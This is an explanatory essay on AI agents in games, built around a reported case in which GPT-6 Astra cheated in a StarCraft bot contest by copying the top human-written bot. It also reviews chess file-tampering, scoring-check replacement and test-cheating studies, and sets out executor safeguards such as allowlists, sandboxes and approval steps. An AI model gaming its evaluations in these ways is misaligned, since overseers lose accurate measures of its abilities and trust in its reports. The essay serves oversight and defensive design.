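Kai McPheeters, who created StarSkirmish, announced the swap on social media and called it cheating. *GPT-6 Astra поймали на читерстве в StarCraft* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the setting. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were competing in Hillclimb, a mode in which a model writes a C++ bot and tries to get it past five levels of opponents, with Stardust and PurpleWave at the top. The model has no time limit and can play unlimited practice games, but the rules forbid it to read its opponents' source code.

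*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) and other reports describe the one-hour contest instead. Hillclimb fits the events better because, by Kotzer's account, Astra struggled through the day and carried on for hours after McPheeters stepped in.

The model's tools are only partly known. Six days before the incident, McPheeters listed those in the one-hour benchmark: a shell (a program that runs typed commands on the computer), a text editor, a memory store, helper models for research, and the tools for compiling and practice. Internet access is not on the list. Hillclimb may have used a different set, but the model downloaded a program, so it must have had some internet connection.

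The reports also don't quote Astra's instructions, and the exact wording matters because a rule against reading an opponent's source code doesn't literally forbid running a finished copy of the opponent. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) describes a debate over whether Astra was cheating or solving its problem in an unexpected way. McPheeters has the stronger argument. As Antipov points out, wins by somebody else's program don't show what code a model can write, which is what the contest is meant to test. A model able to write a *StarCraft* bot can presumably work that out, but it is unclear whether Astra did. One viewer wrote that it "got frustrated", but that is a guess from a run of losses, and only the model's reasoning log could support it.

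McPheeters noticed the swap quickly, according to Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026), though none of the accounts explains how. People were watching the games live, and it is easy to notice when a losing bot suddenly plays like the best bot in the world. An agent that copied a mediocre bot might have gone undetected for longer.

McPheeters then restored Astra's own code and let it continue. A few hours later, Kotzer reports, he said that Astra could now beat top-tier bots. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes him asking online, two days after the swap, whether Astra could avoid losing a thousand games out of a thousand, and answering two hours later that it couldn't. The posts may concern different opponents. The rollback removed the copied files, but if Astra had looked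 at Stardust's code, what it learned could have stayed in its context or notes, and it isn't clear whether McPheeters cleared those too.

On October 15, a new version of the one-hour benchmark ran with web search and page fetching switched off and no other internet access. McPheeters doesn't connect this change with the incident. The change closes the route that Astra took, but it may not close every route. Stardust is a practice opponent in the benchmark, so a copy has to run somewhere. Stardust also dates from 2020 and has public code, so it may well be in a model's training data.

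### Winning at chess by changing the files

The best-known earlier case is a chess experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a powerful chess engine, which they had almost no chance of beating by ordinary play. The models made their moves by typing commands into a shell, which also gave them access to the files that held the game. Some models altered those files to get a winning position.

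OpenAI's o1-preview tried something of this kind in 45 of 122 games (37%) and won that way in seven (6%). DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% or 15% of games (press reports differ) and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

About five in six of o1-preview's attempts failed, so the number of false wins stayed low mostly because the model lacked skill, a protection that disappears as models improve.

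The study has weaknesses as evidence about what models are inclined to do. The researchers told the models to win and did not say that the files were off limits, so the experiment partly measures how a model interprets an ambiguous instruction. The game was also close to hopeless, which makes unusual solutions more attractive than they would be in most tasks. o1-preview's rate fell sharply during the testing period, which the researchers thought might be due to an update by OpenAI, so the reported percentage may describe the model only at the time of testing.

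All of these models are long out of date. A later version of the paper found that OpenAI's o3 also often got around the engine without a hint. Antipov recalls a June 2025 finding by the independent evaluator METR that o3, when given programming tasks, replaced the check on its program so that any solution would count as correct. METR found similar behavior in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks and in under 1% on another. In the first set, the model could see its scoring code. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that what a model can see and reach greatly affects how often it behaves this way.

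The StarSkirmish case is newer and happened in a real contest that nobody had designed as a trap. But it is a single incident, with no count of the runs in which a model could have copied a bot and didn't, so it doesn't show how often models copy bots when they can.

### A shell is part of the action vocabulary

R(V), defined earlier, is the set of states an agent can reach with the vocabulary V. When V contains only game commands, every state in R(V) is a state of the game. A shell adds the state of the rest of the computer, including which files exist, what they contain, and which programs are running. A network connection adds whatever other computers will send.

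An agent that can only make chess moves can get the scoring software to record a win only by winning on the board or by exploiting a bug in the chess program. An agent that also has a shell can get a win recorded by rewriting the board. The software records both kinds of win in the same way, so the designer, who wanted the agent to win by playing chess, has set a goal that rewriting the board also meets.

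An agent has more incentive to copy an existing bot when its own bot is less likely to win. Astra's one-hour bots rarely beat the strongest human-written opponents, while Stardust should win about half its games against a copy of itself. If the agent's goal is a recorded win, downloading Stardust therefore helps it more against Stardust than a great deal of careful programming would. Copying gains the agent little against a weak opponent.

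A designer can add this kind of reach without noticing. Suppose a harness offers four tools:

```
compile()
play_practice(tier)
read_transcript(game_id)
run(command)
```

The last of these four tools accepts any command the machine can run, including commands that do the job of the other three, edit their results or fetch a file from elsewhere. The number of tools is therefore a poor measure of how narrow a vocabulary is, because the range of arguments each tool accepts matters too.

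Reaching outside the game isn't always unwelcome. When the same model read the server's quest database in *World of Warcraft*, the developer didn't object. The action was much the same as in StarSkirmish, where the model also read a file that the game doesn't show, but the two cases differed in whether the person in charge wanted it. The action vocabulary doesn't specify that, so somebody has to write it into the instructions, the executor or both.

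### What an overseer can check

| Vocabulary | What a person can review in advance | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of named actions | Every option | What a long series of options adds up to |
| Keys and mouse | Which inputs the agent may use | What a given press will do at that moment |
| Programs | The full text of each one | Behavior in situations the reader didn't think of |
| Shell with a network | The rules of the machine it runs on | What the agent will fetch, start or change |

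A menu is the easiest kind of action vocabulary to review. A person could read the descriptions of Claude's 37 *Minecraft* tools in an afternoon, remove the ones that seem dangerous and restrict the rest. The reviewer also has to read the code behind each name, since a name like "progress" in Jev's *Pokémon* menu reveals little about what the action does.

With keys, the list of inputs is even shorter, but reviewing it achieves little. W moves the character forward, which may be into a corridor or a lava pool, so the overseer has to judge each press alongside the screen at that moment and usually the presses before and after it. Checking Lumine's 56 minutes of *Genshin Impact* at one output per second would take more than four and a half hours, and the overseer might still not know why the character had walked to the harbor.

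A program is easier to follow because it puts the whole plan in one place, with names a programmer can read. In StarSkirmish, a supervisor could have compared the code in Astra's folder with that of the well-known bots before a match. That comparison is easy to automate, and it would have caught a plain copy, but not one the model had thoroughly rewritten.

It is much harder to tell from the program's text what it will do. LLM Skirmish (2026), in which five models wrote JavaScript for a simpler strategy game, offers some indirect evidence. One GPT-5.2 script with 39 helper functions ranked in the worst tenth of all scripts. Grok 4.1 Fast's scripts had win rates from 6.5% to 75%. Gemini 3 Pro's scripts won 70% of simulated games in the first round but averaged 15% in later rounds, after the model had read the logs of its earlier matches. None of these scripts was meant to be bad, and if a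 program's author can't tell from the code that it will perform badly, a reviewer seeing it for the first time isn't much better placed to do so.

Review also has a theoretical limit, because no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop, let alone whether it will do something harmful. In practice, a reviewer can avoid this problem by accepting only short programs that have a time limit and cannot load further code. The last condition matters most, because a program that downloads and runs a second program may contain only one suspicious line, and the code the reviewer most needs to read has not been downloaded yet.

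Agents can also write too many programs for a person to review easily. The Gemini agents wrote 2,783 programs in 27 hours of *Minecraft*. Reading them at one minute each would have taken a person 46 hours, and the agents would have had to wait for approval. A StarSkirmish bot is a single program that plays many matches, so reading it carefully is practical.

The software can run some checks before play. In LLM Skirmish, it validated each script and returned the error message if validation failed, and the model had up to three attempts to fix the problem. This helps find broken programs, but it would not have flagged Stardust, because Stardust works extremely well.

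### Restrictions in the executor

An overseer who can't read everything can still limit what gets through the executor. In outline, the checks look like this:

```
def execute(action, args, state):
    if action not in ALLOWED:
        return reject("unknown action")
    if not within_limits(action, args):
        return reject("argument not permitted")
    if forbidden_now(action, args, state):
        return reject("not permitted here")
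    if irreversible(action, args, state):
        if not person_approves(action, args):
            return reject("not approved")
    return run(action, args)
```

The executor first checks each action against an *allowlist*, running the actions on the list and rejecting everything else. A blocklist does the opposite, rejecting the listed actions and running the rest. An allowlist is safer when the set of possible actions is large, because a missing entry only stops the agent from doing something useful, and the agent will usually report the problem. If an entry is missing from a blocklist, the agent can take an action that should have been forbidden, and the designer may learn of it from a viewer's post on social media.

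Argument limits do the same for the values inside a call. In StarSkirmish, edit_file could accept only paths inside the bot's own folder, and play_practice only the names of the five tiers. The limits have to be tight to be of much use. If McPheeters had permitted downloads from one large code-hosting site so that models could read a library's documentation, they could also have downloaded the source code of human-written bots. Copying the documentation onto the machine and leaving the network off avoids the problem.

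Some actions are acceptable only in some situations, so the third test takes the state of the game as input. For example, Attack(target) might be permitted against zombies but forbidden against villagers. This rule is easier to enforce when the agent uses named actions than when it controls a mouse.

The strongest evidence that limits on access work comes from programming. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by cheating. The most capable models often cheated. When the researchers hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but a model could still write code that recognized the test cases and returned the expected answers. The evidence from StarSkirmish is much less clear. Its 45 later runs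 without internet access produced no reported copying, but nobody knows how many would have copied with a connection.

Hiding the tests makes it harder for honest programmers to find their mistakes. Similarly, a designer who removed Stardust from the practice list to keep it out of reach might end up with worse bots.

The last check is to get a person's approval before an irreversible step, such as overwriting the only save file, releasing a trained creature or sending a message to another player. It works best when such steps are rare. If 1% of the Gemini agents' programs had needed approval, a person would have reviewed 28 requests in 27 hours, which is manageable if someone else covers the night. If every program had needed approval, the reviewers would soon have started approving requests without reading them.

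Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this trade-off in Claude Code, its programming agent. The company put the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with limited access to files and the network, and let it work freely there. In internal use, this cut permission requests by 84%. The figure doesn't measure how many accidents were prevented, but a person who gets fewer requests can give each one more attention. A game-playing agent could likewise act freely inside the game world and ask permission only before doing something that would affect anything outside it or destroy progress.

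### Where restrictions fall short

Narrow vocabularies can make an agent worse at its job. Missing commands lowered the score of the best command-line agent in *GUI vs. CLI* by about 21 percentage points. Restrictions made for safety can reduce performance less. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that protects an office agent from malicious instructions hidden in emails and documents. CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy. It completed 77% of the test tasks with these protections, compared with 84% for an agent without them.

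Seven points is a real loss, but many developers would accept it if the agent had access to their bank account. Restricting a game bot may not reduce its performance at all. For example, a chess harness that accepts only legal moves blocks nothing a player needs. The loss depends on whether the agent also needs the forbidden actions for legitimate parts of the task, and in a contest about writing one's own bot, it has no legitimate need to download other people's.

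Even without a shell, an agent can also combine harmless actions to produce results its designers never intended. Reviewing 37 tools one at a time is quick, but there are about 5 quadrillion ways to choose ten of them in a row. Claude let its team faint in *Pokémon Red* by choosing ordinary battle moves, and the *Minecraft* agents reset a stuck dragon by walking off an edge. In an even older example, mentioned in Slashdot's story, an early OpenAI model used glitches to finish *Sonic the Hedgehog* levels faster.

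An executor can catch some of these by keeping count. It might pause the agent after three lost battles in a row, or when all four characters die within ten minutes. Such rules produce false alarms, since a weak team also loses three battles in a row. They also catch only patterns that somebody has anticipated. For the others, an overseer still has to read the agent's notes and reasoning.

A more fundamental objection is that a restriction changes what an agent can do but not what it tries to do. Without a network connection, Astra couldn't have downloaded Stardust. It might still have been willing to do so given the chance, and its developers would have known less about the model. In this sense, the October version of the benchmark is safer but less informative than the version in which the incident happened.

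The designer can recover part of that information by logging every rejected request. If an agent asks five times for a file outside its folder, the designer learns something about the agent, and no harm is done because the file stays closed. But an agent that can see the limits may never ask, so an empty log is little evidence of what it would do elsewhere. An error message such as "Argument not permitted" helps an agent that has mistyped a path, but it also helps one that is looking for the edge of the permitted area.

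Changing what the model tries to do requires other methods, such as training and clear instructions. In ImpossibleBench, strict wording and an option to stop and hand the problem to a person both reduced cheating, by amounts that varied between models and tasks. Such an option would have suited Hillclimb, where an agent that can't beat the best bot in the world is told to keep climbing, with no deadline and no approved way to report that it is stuck.

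All of this depends on the executor working as intended. A check on file paths can fail if a shortcut inside the permitted folder points to a file outside it. The agent's code may be able to overwrite a check that runs beside it, as could happen with Mineflayer. A capable model working on a task will also test the limits more thoroughly than the developer did, even if it isn't trying to break them.

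The usual safeguard is to use more than one layer of protection. LLM Skirmish ran each model in its own container, a closed-off environment on the machine, and the tournament software sent it prompts from outside. A mistake in one tool's argument check then matters less, because the container still has no access to the other players' scripts. If two independent layers each let through one bad action in a hundred, together they would let through one in ten thousand. Real layers are rarely independent, since one developer often sets up both and makes the same oversight twice. A second layer is still worth having, and for a contest like StarSkirmish the easiest one is to leave the machine disconnected from the internet.
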